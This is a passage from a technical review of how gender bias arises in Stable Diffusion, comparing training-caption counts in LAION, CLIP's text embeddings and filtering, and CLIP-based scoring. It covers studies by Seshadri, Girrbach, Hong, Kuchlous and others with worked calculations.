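The LAION figures also depend on CLIP, because CLIP chose the pictures. If it scores a woman in scrubs as a better match for "nurse" than a man in scrubs, the search returns too many women, and the amplification looks smaller than it is. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge this problem and set a low threshold to limit it. The search also ignored the captions, so a picture of a woman in scrubs captioned "Sarah on her birthday" counts as a picture of a nurse, although the denoiser learned nothing about the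 word "nurse" from it.

### Counting pictures by their captions

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, published in its final form in 2024, started from the captions instead. For each of 62 occupations, they searched LAION for captions containing the word and took 500 at random. They then used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 to generate 500 images for each of four neutral prompts. In both sets, they kept only images with a single detectable face whose gender CLIP classified with at least 90% confidence. (On a sample of 200 images, CLIP matched the majority vote of seven people 98% of the time.)

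Let $G$ be the percentage of women in the generated images for an occupation and $T$ the percentage in its training images. The amplification is

$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|,$$

in percentage points. For the mechanics at the start of this section, $T=17.6$ and $G=1.6$, so $A=48.4-32.4=16.0$. Averaged over occupations and prompts, it was 12.57 points for version 1.4 and 12.07 for version 1.5.

Here are some of the occupations behind the average for version 1.4, with the percentage of women in each set of images:

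| Occupation | Training images | "A photo of the face of a …" | "A portrait photo of a …" | "A photo of a … smiling" | "A photo of a … at work" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 88.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| engineer | 20.6 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| mechanic | 17.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 35.3 |
| attorney | 29.2 | 42.8 | 9.4 | 43.1 | 65.1 |
| surgeon | 30.2 | 82.5 | 15.6 | 67.6 | 82.5 |
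| supervisor | 65.2 | 18.3 | 4.8 | 16.6 | 14.9 |

The gender lean of an occupation's word vector cannot explain the differences between prompts for the same occupation. In CLIP's text encoder, each word's vector depends only on that word and the words before it, so "A photo of a mechanic smiling" and "A photo of a mechanic at work" have identical vectors up to and including "mechanic". Yet women made up 0.2% of the images for one prompt and 35.3% for the other. The vectors after "mechanic", and the denoiser's response to them, must account for that difference.

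The average also omits surgeons and supervisors for the "face" prompt. Seshadri and colleagues exclude any occupation whose majority gender changes between the training images and the output, because they can't class such a reversal as amplifying or reducing the same bias. Based on their published figures, this removes 14 of the 62 occupations for that prompt in version 1.4. The share of women changed by about 30 percentage points on average in those 14, compared with 12 in the other 48, and it rose in eight of the 14. The average therefore leaves out many of the largest gaps between LAION and the generated images, and a simple account of amplified stereotypes doesn't explain them.

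### Captions name the unexpected gender more often

For the remaining occupations, Seshadri and colleagues argue that most of the amplification comes from choosing the wrong training images for comparison. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the LAION sample, 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had captions that indicated the person's gender with a word, pronoun or name, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Across occupations, captions contained fewer female indicators where women were more common in the pictures (a correlation of −0.46).

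We can work out what this does to 1,000 pictures of mechanics:

| | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All captions with "mechanic" | 176 | 824 | 17.6% |
| Captions that indicate gender | 120 | 247 | 32.7% |
| Captions that do not | 56 | 577 | 8.9% |

A neutral prompt should be compared with the last row, which covers captions that leave gender out. From pictures captioned "female mechanic", the denoiser learns what to draw for that phrase, whose embedding differs from the neutral prompt's. If the denoiser fitted its data perfectly and was sampled without guidance, about 9% of the people it drew for captions that leave gender out would be women. Comparing that figure with the share of women across all the captions would suggest that the generator had amplified the bias by nearly 9 points, even though it had added none.

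In general, let $p$ be the share of women over all captions, and let $g_w$ and $g_m$ be the shares of women's and men's pictures whose captions indicate gender. The share of women among the remaining captions, $p_0$, follows from

$$\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-g_w}{1-g_m}.$$

Most nurses are women, so suppose the mechanics' rates are reversed, with captions mentioning gender for 68% of male nurses and 30% of female nurses. Women would then make up 94.5% of the nurses whose captions don't mention gender, compared with 88.8% over all captions. The 94.5% is the right comparison for "a photo of a nurse", which doesn't mention gender either. Stable Diffusion's output for that prompt is 100% women, so the gap would be 5.5 points instead of 11.2.

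The correction therefore shrinks the gap by about half for nurses and by a similar share for mechanics, where 7.3 of the 16 points remain. Seshadri and colleagues illustrate their argument with engineers, an example in which the correction removes the whole gap. Women make up 25% of the training pictures of engineers overall, 40% of those whose captions indicate gender and 10% of those whose captions don't, and they also make up 10% of the model's output. But in the detailed figures, only version 1.5 with the "face" prompt matches this example, at 10.6%. Every other combination of version and prompt gave less than 3%, so some amplification usually remains for engineers even after the correction.

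### How much amplification survives matching

Captions and prompts differ in more than gender words. A random caption with "president" may be about the head of a company or a basketball team, whereas Stable Diffusion usually draws a national leader for "A photo of the face of a president". (Friedrich and colleagues had a similar problem with "the face of a dishwasher", which mostly produced kitchen appliances.) Seshadri and colleagues therefore also chose the 500 captions most similar to each prompt. They measured similarity with Sentence-BERT, a text-only model, to avoid the biases of Stable Diffusion's own encoder. In a last test, they used the original training captions as prompts and generated ten images from each.

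| Comparison | Amplification in 1.4 | Amplification in 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions without gender indicators | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Most similar, without gender indicators | 4.35 | 3.59 |
| Training captions as prompts | 0.68 | – |
| Training captions as prompts, without gender indicators | 2.05 | – |

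Matching the captions in both respects removed about two thirds of the amplification. The remainder varied by prompt. In version 1.4, it was 1.11 points for the "face" prompt and 8.72 points for the "portrait" prompt. For two of the four prompts, the remainder was not significantly different from zero.

The 0.68 is less impressive than it looks because, when a caption indicates gender, the generator only has to follow it, and it did so 98% of the time. The 2.05 is a fairer figure, but it may still be low because averaging over captions can hide the effect of guidance. Suppose details in half the captions for an occupation favor a woman by 7 to 3, and details in the other half favor a man by the same odds. By the earlier arithmetic, a guidance scale of 2 would produce 84% women for the first half and 16% for the second. Every caption's result is more extreme, but the average is still 50%,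 so $A$ does not change. A single fixed prompt has no such averaging. The ten images per caption would allow a direct check, since strong guidance should make the people in each set mostly the same gender.

Selecting captions by similarity could also hide some amplification. If Sentence-BERT encodes the usual stereotypes, it might rank a caption about a female teacher as closer to "teacher" than one about a male teacher. The comparison set would then be more skewed, which would bring $T$ closer to $G$. Seshadri and colleagues recognise this risk. Removing captions with gender indicators should reduce it, but captions can also imply gender by mentioning clothes or beards.

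In later work, Roos and colleagues accept the caption-mismatch explanation but note that some amplification remains. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) covers four generations of Stable Diffusion and 20 occupations. On average, the models underrepresented women by 20 to 46 percentage points relative to the US workforce, and SDXL was more skewed than both version 1.5 and the later Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The study calls this bias amplification, but it compares the models' output with the workforce, not with their training data. Measuring how much the models added to the bias in that data would require a matched caption count for each generation.

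### What remains for CLIP to explain

Friedrich and colleagues used version 1.5 and the prompt "A photo of the face of a …". For the same version and prompt, Seshadri and colleagues found that matching reduced amplification from 10.87 points to 1.55. We can't apply this reduction directly to the 56% of occupations that Friedrich and colleagues found amplified, because they chose their training pictures by image. But their search would have included female firefighters whose captions called them female, so their LAION figures are also a poor guide to what a neutral prompt should produce. Much of the shift that they partly attributed to CLIP can probably be explained without it.

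Some of the remainder could still come from CLIP, since an imperfectly trained denoiser may not fully distinguish prompts whose embeddings are close together. Some could also come from guidance, or from differences between prompts and captions that the matching missed. A small average could also result from large positive and negative errors cancelling out. Before matching, $A$ for the "face" prompt in version 1.4 ranged from −13.6 for attorneys to +30.6 for technicians.

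Even if the share of women in the generated images matched the share in the training data for every occupation, we wouldn't know how the bias reached the images. A skewed text embedding and a skewed denoiser can produce the same share of women and the same training loss. A match would be evidence against CLIP adding to LAION's skew, but CLIP could still carry that skew into the images. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the encoder's contribution because CLIP's training data isn't public.

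The most informative occupations would be those where LAION's captions and CLIP's text embeddings lean toward opposite genders. "Librarian" looks like one. In the probe by Kuchlous and colleagues, its embedding was slightly closer to "male librarian" than to "female librarian", although subtracting the probe's average male lean would put it on the female side. In LAION, 74% of the librarians are women, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew between 84% and 95% women, depending on the prompt. The images therefore lean the same way as the captions and the opposite way from the uncorrected probe result.

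## Predicting model bias from counts over all of LAION-400M

Testing one word, such as "librarian", can't separate the two routes, because a small bias could be an accident of the probe or of the 500 captions sampled. A better test would use thousands of words, with a full count of the training pictures for each. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in the whole dataset and compared the counts with the biases of CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

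### Finding and labelling the people

LAION distributes the web addresses of images, and some no longer work. The team's copy, from September 2022, has about 376 million image-caption pairs, or 90.7% of the original. The YOLO11 detector drew a box around each person it found, for a total of 276.8 million boxes (an appendix gives 267.4 million). One human annotator checked 200 images and found that 82.5% were boxed correctly, 10% had a box around something other than a person, and 7.5% were missing a box for someone.

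The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels because automatic gender labels for boxes that small did not agree well with human labels. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

To label that many boxes, the team trained a classifier. Three vision-language models first sorted a sample of 3 million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". The team selected 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed (with a looser rule for "mixed", which was rare) and used most of them to fine-tune SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. The classifier was right on 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing, but those were easy cases because the models had already agreed on them. On two collections with human labels, Phase and FACET, it scored 95% and 90%. The team attributes the lower score to errors in FACET's labels.

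Two people also labelled 648 boxes by hand, and the classifier never confused men with women. However, it sometimes assigned a gender where the labellers chose "unclear", apparently because of clothing, even when most of the person was hidden. This could skew the counts for occupations. For example, if the classifier labels half-hidden figures in scrubs as female, the share of women counted for "nurse" will be too high.

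### Bias scores for the data and the models

Girrbach and colleagues took their words from two lists. One has 3,488 social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". The other, So-B-IT, has 405 keywords, including many adjectives. After removing words that were missing from a standard dictionary database or appeared fewer than 100 times in LAION-400M, they kept 2,261 categories from the first list and 356 from the second.

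The dataset's bias for a word is the share of pictures that show women, counting only pictures that have the word in their caption and show either only women or only men. CLIP's bias score for a word is the word's average cosine similarity to pictures of women minus its average similarity to pictures of men, divided by the standard deviation of its similarities to all the pictures. A positive score means a bias towards women.

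For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, they used the prompt "A picture of a …" and counted only images with exactly one person whose gender a vision-language model could label. They aimed for 100 such images per word but stopped after 500 attempts. The two models together account for 742,000 images.

The team then fitted a straight line from dataset bias to model bias. $R^2$ is the fraction of the variation between words that the line accounts for. These are the results for the first list:

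| Model | Pictures used as the probe | Correlation | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-400M | LAION-400M | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Same | Phase and CausalFaces | 0.75 and 0.80 | 0.57 and 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | – | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | – | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The CLIP rows use the same encoder and the same words, so the range from 0.57 to 0.71 comes entirely from the choice of pictures. Twelve CLIP models showed the same pattern. The fits were weaker for So-B-IT, probably because captions often use its adjectives for things other than people.

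The results for race were inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white. About 28% of the boxes were labelled White, four times the share of the next largest group. The race labels are also less certain. More than half the boxes had no clear race label, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.64 between the race classifier and the human annotators and 0.65 between the annotators themselves.

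### What "60–70%" means

The abstract summarises these fits by saying that a straight line "predicts 60–70% of gender bias". It's easy to read this as saying that the data cause 60–70% of the skew in pictures of nurses, and the model causes the rest. But $R^2$ is about differences between words:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c (Y_c-\hat Y_c)^2}{\sum_c (Y_c-\bar Y)^2},$$

where $Y_c$ is the model's bias for word $c$, $\hat Y_c$ is the line's prediction and $\bar Y$ is the average over all words. The line can have any slope and any starting point. Here are three invented generators, with the percentage of women for each occupation:

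| Occupation | Training pictures | Faithful generator | Exaggerating generator | Male-shifted generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 70 | 70 | 90 | 55 |
| teacher | 60 | 60 | 70 | 45 |
| lawyer | 40 | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| mechanic | 30 | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| $R^2$ | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The exaggerating generator doubles every skew and the male-shifted one produces 15 percentage points fewer women in every occupation, but a linear fit on the training data still predicts each of the three generators' percentages perfectly. A high $R^2$ can therefore occur with any amount of amplification. Measuring amplification requires the slope and intercept of the fitted line, or a direct comparison of percentages like that of Seshadri and colleagues.

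Girrbach and colleagues suggest that the unexplained 36% for Stable Diffusion 1.1 comes from more complex effects of the data or from amplification by the model. Some of it must also come from measurement, so it can't all be attributed to the model. The counts include captions that name a gender, whereas the prompts don't name one. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B and subsets of it, not on LAION-400M, though the team expects the two datasets to be similar. Sampling noise is minor, since 100 images give a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised $R^2$ by only one to three points.

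The figure could also overstate how well the data predict stereotypes. A list of thousands of social roles is likely to include words that are gendered by definition, such as "widow" or "monk", and both the data and the model's output will match those definitions. Suppose the data explain half the variation in the output for ordinary words, whose shares of women in the output have a variance of 0.06. Suppose also that one word in ten is gendered by definition, half of them male and half female, with shares of exactly 0 or 1 in both the data and the output. If the same line fits both groups, $R^2$ rises from 0.50 for the ordinary words to 0.66 for the whole list. Separate results for occupations would avoid this problem.

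A smaller risk is that the labels share errors. InternVL3-2B, one of the three models that labelled the classifier's training boxes, also labelled the people in Stable Diffusion's images. If it makes the same clothing-related errors in both sets of labels, the data and the output will look more alike than they are.

### One cause behind both routes

Even if counts from LAION-400M perfectly predicted the bias in Stable Diffusion's output, they wouldn't show how the bias arose, because the common-cause problem that affects the embedding probes applies here too.

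The fits for CLIP and Stable Diffusion also describe separate systems, not two stages of one. The CLIP models in the comparison were trained on LAION-400M, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 use OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on OpenAI's unreleased data. That data came from much the same web, so the bias of OpenAI's encoder probably correlates with the LAION counts too. The counts could therefore predict bias in the images even if it came from the encoder rather than the denoiser.

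A little arithmetic shows how well either route could explain the result. Let $D$ be the dataset's bias, $E$ the lean of OpenAI's encoder and $Y$ the skew of the output, and assume that all the relationships are linear. If only the encoder affected the output, the correlation between $D$ and $Y$ would be

$$r_{YD}=r_{YE}\,r_{ED}.$$

Multiplying the correlation between the encoder and the output (0.89) by the correlation between the encoder and LAION (0.90) gives 0.80, which matches what Girrbach and colleagues found. A denoiser that learned its bias from LAION and was unaffected by the encoder's bias could also give 0.80.

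The formula allows the encoder-only explanation only if the lean of OpenAI's encoder correlates with the LAION counts at 0.80 or more, because $r_{YE}$ can't exceed 1. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M reached only 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the probe, so an encoder trained on other data might well fall below 0.80. The correlation would be easy to compute for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but a value just below 0.80 wouldn't rule out the explanation, because a probe gives only a rough measure of the lean that reaches the denoiser.

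### Adding the encoder to the regression

The regression suggested earlier for the embedding probes could help to separate the routes. It predicts the output from the data and the encoder together:

$$Y_c=\beta_0+\beta_D D_c+\beta_E E_c+u_c.$$

For each word $c$, $Y_c$ is the log-odds that a generated image shows a woman, $D_c is the same log-odds for the denoiser's training pictures, $E_c$ is the gender lean of the text encoder, and $u_c$ is what remains unexplained. $E_c$ must be measured on the encoder that the generator uses. If $\beta_E$ is near zero, the encoder's lean adds little to what the training pictures already predict, and the reverse holds if $\beta_D$ is near zero.

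Girrbach and colleagues did not run this regression, but their word list is long enough for it. With all variables scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of $\beta_E$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{n\,(1-r_{ED}^2)}}.$$

For 2,261 words, an $R^2$ of 0.64 and a correlation of 0.84 between the predictors $D$ and $E$, the standard error of each standardized regression coefficient is 0.023. Even an effect of 0.05 would be detectable despite this correlation.

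Errors in the counts are a much bigger problem. Suppose the encoder's lean has no effect on the output. Also suppose that the true share of women in the training pictures correlates at 0.9 with both the output and the encoder's lean, and that counting errors make up a fifth of the variance in the measured share. The regression would then give a coefficient of 0.46 for the encoder and 0.43 for the data, because the encoder's lean works as a second measurement of the same web pictures, without the counting errors. The data alone would have an $R^2$ of 0.65, close to the published figures for Stable Diffusion, so those figures would not reveal the problem.

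Errors of that size are plausible when the counts come from LAION-400M and include captions that name a gender. Better counts would come from the images the denoiser was trained on and include only captions that, like the prompt, don't mention gender.

A placebo test would help even more, rerunning the regression with the lean of a CLIP model that the generator doesn't use. If that lean predicts the generator's bias as well as the lean of its actual encoder, $\beta_E$ probably reflects web data that all these models share. The most convincing result would be a crossover, where OpenAI's lean predicts better for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and OpenCLIP's predicts better for 2.1. If OpenCLIP's lean did better only because it mirrors LAION, it should do better for both versions, since both denoisers were trained on LAION.

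This would require no new images for version 1.4, because Girrbach and colleagues released the images they generated. They also provide the gender labels for LAION-400M on request. Version 2.1 would need a new set of images.

### CLIP models trained on different data

The crossover can only work if encoders trained on different data have different biases. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. It used association tests like the one Struppek and colleagues applied to lookalike letters, but measured whether a group is closer to pleasant than to unpleasant words or pictures. The tests compared flowers with insects, musical instruments with weapons, European Americans with African Americans, women with men, and young people with old people. Running 26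 tests on each model, with various combinations of text and images, gave 3,406 effect sizes.

A regression then related the effect sizes to each model's training data, architecture, number of parameters and dataset size. Here are some of the differences from models trained on CC12M, a set of 12 million pairs in which a generic token replaces people's names:

| Training data | Difference in effect size | 95% interval |
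|---|---|---|
| DFN, selected by a neural network | 0.61 | 0.38 to 0.84 |
| CommonPool | 0.40 | 0.19 to 0.61 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 0.35 | 0.16 to 0.54 |
| LAION | 0.33 | 0.13 to 0.54 |
| YFCC15M, from Flickr | 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.44 |

All of these differences except the last are significant at the 1% level. No architecture was significant at that level, and neither was the number of parameters or the size of the dataset. Ghate and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data is the most significant predictor of bias. They don't say how much of the variation it explains, so we can't compare their result with the 60–70%.

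These coefficients average over all the tests, including those on flowers and weapons. On the flower and weapon tests, higher scores correlated with better performance on ordinary image tasks, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.82. An encoder that places weapons near unpleasant words has learned a reasonable association, so part of the difference between DFN and CC12M may reflect better encoders rather than more prejudice. None of the tests covers occupations.

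OpenAI's data and LAION differ by only 0.02 here, far less than the uncertainty in either estimate. LAION's creators filtered their pairs with OpenAI's CLIP, which may have made the two more alike. If the two were this similar for occupations, the change of encoder between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 would be a poor test of whether encoders matter. However, these two encoders did differ on Wu and colleagues' prompts. Two encoders can also have the same average bias but disagree about individual words, and the crossover requires only that kind of disagreement.

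### Dividing the skew among contributors

Regressions take the training data as they are, while retraining on chosen subsets shows what happens when the data change. The Shapley value, from game theory, turns such experiments into a score for each contributor. For $n$ contributors, let $v(S)$ be some property of the model trained only on the data from the group $S$. Contributor $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

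where $N$ is the set of all contributors. This is the average change from adding $i$'s data, over all the groups that $i$ could join.

Shapley values are useful when either of two causes can produce the same bias. Suppose the causes are the encoder's data and the denoiser's pictures, and half the generated nurses are women when both are balanced. In this invented example, switching only the encoder's data to ordinary data raises the share of women by 10 points, switching only the pictures raises it by 30, and switching both also raises it by 30. Once both are ordinary, balancing the encoder's data again would change nothing, which could make the encoder look irrelevant. The Shapley value averages a cause's effect when it is switched first and when it is switched second, which gives ½(10 + 0) = 5 points for the encoder's data and ½(30 + 20) = 25 for the pictures. These scores divide the full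 30 points between the two causes, but a score of 5 doesn't mean that balancing the encoder's data alone would remove 5 points of skew.

Published applications divide credit among people or organisations that supplied pictures. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, trained a face generator on 895 pictures of 50 celebrities and measured how much each celebrity's pictures added to the diversity of the generated faces. They sorted the faces into 20 clusters by appearance and measured diversity by the entropy $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of faces in cluster $k$. Entropy is highest when all clusters are equally common.

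Fifty contributors form about $10^{15}$ possible groups, so the team sampled some of them. They removed about three quarters of the generator's weights and fine-tuned the rest for 500 steps, instead of retraining from scratch for each group. This took 23 minutes per group, about a tenth of the time full retraining needed.

They tested the scores on 100 new groups, each with half the celebrities, by retraining a full model for each. The rank correlation between predicted and actual diversity was 0.26, compared with 0.22 for the best simple alternative, based on pixel similarity. That is weak, but the ranking was still informative. Removing the 40% of celebrities with the highest scores lowered diversity by 7.8%, and training only on the top 60% raised it by 20%. As expected, celebrities with high scores tended to belong to the less common clusters.

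*SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) estimates the scores without retraining. It assumes that a model trained on fewer contributors would generate the same images for each remaining prompt as the full model. To imitate a smaller training set, the method generates images from the full model using only the remaining contributors' prompts. It then fits a set of decision trees to the results and computes Shapley values from the trees. For a version of the generator FLUX.1 fine-tuned on products from 100 brands, the rank correlation for diversity was 0.32, compared with 0.20 for the earlier method, although the 95% intervals overlap.

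Lu and colleagues also audited a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on skin images from ten hospitals. Two classifiers, one for sex and one for melanoma, gave correlated scores on the generated images (0.21), although the two should be nearly unrelated. The method identified one hospital as the main source, and its pictures contained a lot of visible hair, which is associated with male patients. When the team retrained the model without that hospital's images, the correlation fell to 0.0005, which is good evidence that the method had identified the source correctly. The paper's $p$-value of 0.00039 for this second correlation must be a mistake, because a correlation that close to zero is not significant in a sample of this size.

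The shortcut in SurrogateSHAP would not work for "a photo of a nurse", because it assumes that the images for a given prompt stay the same when the training data change, and the open question is how those images would change. If someone removed every male nurse from the training pictures but kept the caption "nurse", the method would still predict the original mix of men and women. It also keeps the text encoder fixed, so it can't attribute any of the bias to the encoder's own training data.

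Full retraining would avoid the assumption, but it is impractical at the scale of the SurrogateSHAP tests, which involved between 10 and 258 contributors and up to 800 sampled groups. CompVis puts the training of Stable Diffusion 1 at 150,000 processor-hours, so training 800 such models would take 120 million processor-hours. With only two contributors, the encoder's data and the denoiser's pictures, there are four groups to train. A controlled encoder swap needs the same four combinations of ordinary and balanced data, so one experiment could provide both the direct comparison and the Shapley values.

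## CLIP as a filter of training data and a judge of generated images

Attributing part of a bias to the encoder's training data and part to the denoiser's training images assumes that developers could have changed one without changing the other. In Stable Diffusion the two are linked, because LAION's creators used OpenAI's CLIP to decide which web images to keep. Researchers also use CLIP after generation to label the people in images and to score how well the images match their prompts. CLIP's association between nurses and women could therefore affect the measured bias even if the text encoder had no influence on the images.

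### How LAION chose its pairs

LAION's pairs come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The captions are alt text, the description a web page supplies in case an image doesn't load, and many have little to do with the picture. To remove the worst matches, LAION's creators computed the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for each image and its caption, and discarded every pair below a threshold. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports a threshold of 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B's English pairs. For LAION-5B as a whole, this step reduced about 50 billion pairs to 5 billion.

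When a filter discards most of its input, a small difference between two groups' average scores can produce a large difference in their pass rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores of pictures captioned "mechanic" follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.04, averaging 0.25 for pictures of men and 0.24 for pictures of women. At a threshold of 0.28, 22.7% of the men's pictures pass but only 15.9% of the women's. The filter multiplies the odds that a picture shows a woman by the ratio of the two pass rates, about 0.7, so a pool with 30% women would have 23% after filtering. The denoiser would learn the lower figure from LAION, and a researcher who counted LAION's pictures would attribute the whole skew to the data, including the part the filter added.

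### Which people the filter removed

Hong and colleagues repeated this kind of filtering on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, the unfiltered collection behind the DataComp benchmark. They scored the pairs with CLIP ViT-L/14 and kept the top 30%, which corresponded to a threshold of 0.243.

To label people, they ran a sample of 100,000 images through Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face classifier, and kept about 11,000 with exactly one face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. The share of women therefore fell from 41% to 38%. The team also grouped the same faces by their similarity, in CLIP's own image space, to photographs of people who had reported their gender and race. The gap was smaller with these labels but had the same direction:

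| Pairs | Share that passed the filter |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 30% |
| English captions | 48% |
| Captions with "woman" or "women" | 61% |
| Faces grouped with women | 25% |
| Faces grouped with men | 28% |
| Faces grouped with Black women | 29% |
| Faces grouped with Black men | 35% |

Split by age, female faces passed more often than male faces below 20 and less often above 20. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" failed much more often than captions with other identity words. Hong and colleagues call the general pattern "exclusion amplification", meaning that groups with few pictures lose a larger share of them. The pattern doesn't hold for race. Pictures grouped with Asian people passed least often, but those grouped with Black people passed most often, ahead of the White group, which made up 66.8% of the faces.

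These differences show what the filter did to CommonPool, but not why. Hong and colleagues point out that pictures of one group may come more often from websites with careful alt text, so even an unbiased measure of how well images match their captions would favour that group. One result, however, looks like a stereotype in CLIP. Captions containing "career" or "technology" passed more often when they also had a word for men than a word for women, while the reverse was true of "queen" and "girl".

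The audit has no counts for occupations. Faces that Rekognition labeled as women's passed the filter 0.87 times as often as those it labeled as men's. If the same ratio held for mechanics, filtering would lower a 30% share of women to 27%. The effect could be larger for occupations with a strong stereotype, and for nurses filtering could instead raise the share of women. Counting the people in CommonPool whose captions name an occupation, before and after filtering, would measure these effects without training any model.

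Stable Diffusion 1.4 also finished its training on images selected by a second filter, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a simple model on top of CLIP that estimates how attractive an image is. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) found that images whose captions mention women were more likely to score 6.5 or higher, while those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were more likely to score lower. This filter may partly offset the first filter's effect on gender.

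If a different CLIP would have produced a different LAION, then part of the apparent effect of the training data comes from the CLIP model that filtered it. An experiment that swaps only the text encoder would miss this part, because it trains every denoiser on the same LAION pictures. Stable Diffusion 2 has the same problem, because OpenAI's CLIP selected the training pictures for both its denoiser and its OpenCLIP encoder. Ghate and colleagues found high bias in CLIP models trained on DFN, a dataset of image-text pairs selected by a neural network. This is weak evidence that such selection matters for encoders in general.

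### When CLIP labels the people

CLIP can also distort measurements of the generated images, a risk noted earlier for the portraits that Kuchlous and colleagues used it to sort by gender. Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of men and women for every occupation, but 10% of the people in each are hard to classify. If CLIP labels the unclear people in scrubs as women and those in overalls as men, it will count 55% women among the nurses and 45% among the mechanics. If "nurse" is also closer to "woman" in CLIP's text space and "mechanic" closer to "man", the embeddings will seem to predict the gender split in the pictures, even though women are 50% of both groups.

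Seshadri and colleagues compared CLIP's labels with human labels and found an error rate of roughly 2%. Errors at that rate can't move an overall share by more than about two percentage points, although they could be concentrated in a few occupations.

A classifier with no connection to CLIP, such as the one Friedrich and colleagues used, is a better safeguard. Hong and colleagues could compare CLIP's groups with Rekognition's labels. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three vision-language models label 16 frames of each generated video and took a majority vote. On 400 videos, the result correlated with human labels at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity. But the annotators only had to check whether a video showed the attribute named in its prompt, which is probably easier than classifying people in videos generated from neutral prompts.

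A majority vote removes errors peculiar to one model, but not errors that all three models learned from similar web pictures. People may make the same mistakes when they see scrubs or a toolbox. Cropping each image to the face before labeling would hide most of these clues.

### CLIPScore on one set of medical photographs

CLIPScore is a common automatic measure of how well an image matches its prompt, based on the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the two. Kuchlous and colleagues audited it with photographs of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images. They scored the whole set against "doctor" and then against "nurse". (The last column is not in the paper and is the average of the other two.)

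| Prompt | Photographs of men | Photographs of women | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.790 |
| nurse | 0.772 | 0.833 | 0.803 |

Scoring the same photographs against both words helps rule out picture clarity as the explanation. The pictures of women scored higher than those of men for "nurse" and lower for "doctor", whereas clearer pictures would have scored higher for both. Clothing could still explain some of the difference, for example if more of the women wore scrubs and more of the men wore white coats. The paper doesn't report the number of photographs or a margin of error.

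A generator's score is normally the average over its images. If a share $q$ of them show women, and $s_w$ and $s_m$ are the average scores for women and men, the generator receives

$$S(q)=q\,s_w+(1-q)\,s_m.$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so its maximum is always at one end. For "nurse", a generator that draws only women scores 0.833 and a balanced one scores 0.803, even if every picture is equally good. Kuchlous and colleagues' figures show that a generator with only male doctors and only female nurses scores about 2.5% higher than a balanced one, averaged over the two prompts. They report this advantage as over 5%, but that is the advantage over a generator that draws only female doctors and only male nurses.

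They also prove when the mix would not matter. If men and women truly match the prompt equally well, and the score's average error is at most $\alpha$ for each group separately, then a generator's average score is within $\alpha$ of the true value for any $q$. Under these conditions, the two groups' average scores can differ by at most $2\alpha$, so CLIPScore's gap of 0.061 for "nurse" means that $\alpha$ is at least 0.03.

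One proposed remedy is to score each image against both "male nurse" and "female nurse" and keep the higher score. This score stayed roughly constant as the proportion of men changed. Averaging the image vectors before scoring them helped little.

A gap of 0.03 is small, but it could determine which of two otherwise about equally good versions of a generator scores higher. A developer who chose by CLIPScore would then release the more stereotyped version, and CLIP would have biased the product even if the generator didn't use it to encode prompts.

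### Scorers used to tune generators

Developers also tune generators to raise such scores. The scorers they use, called reward models, usually learn from people's choices between images. Two of the best known, HPS and PickScore, are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on such choices.

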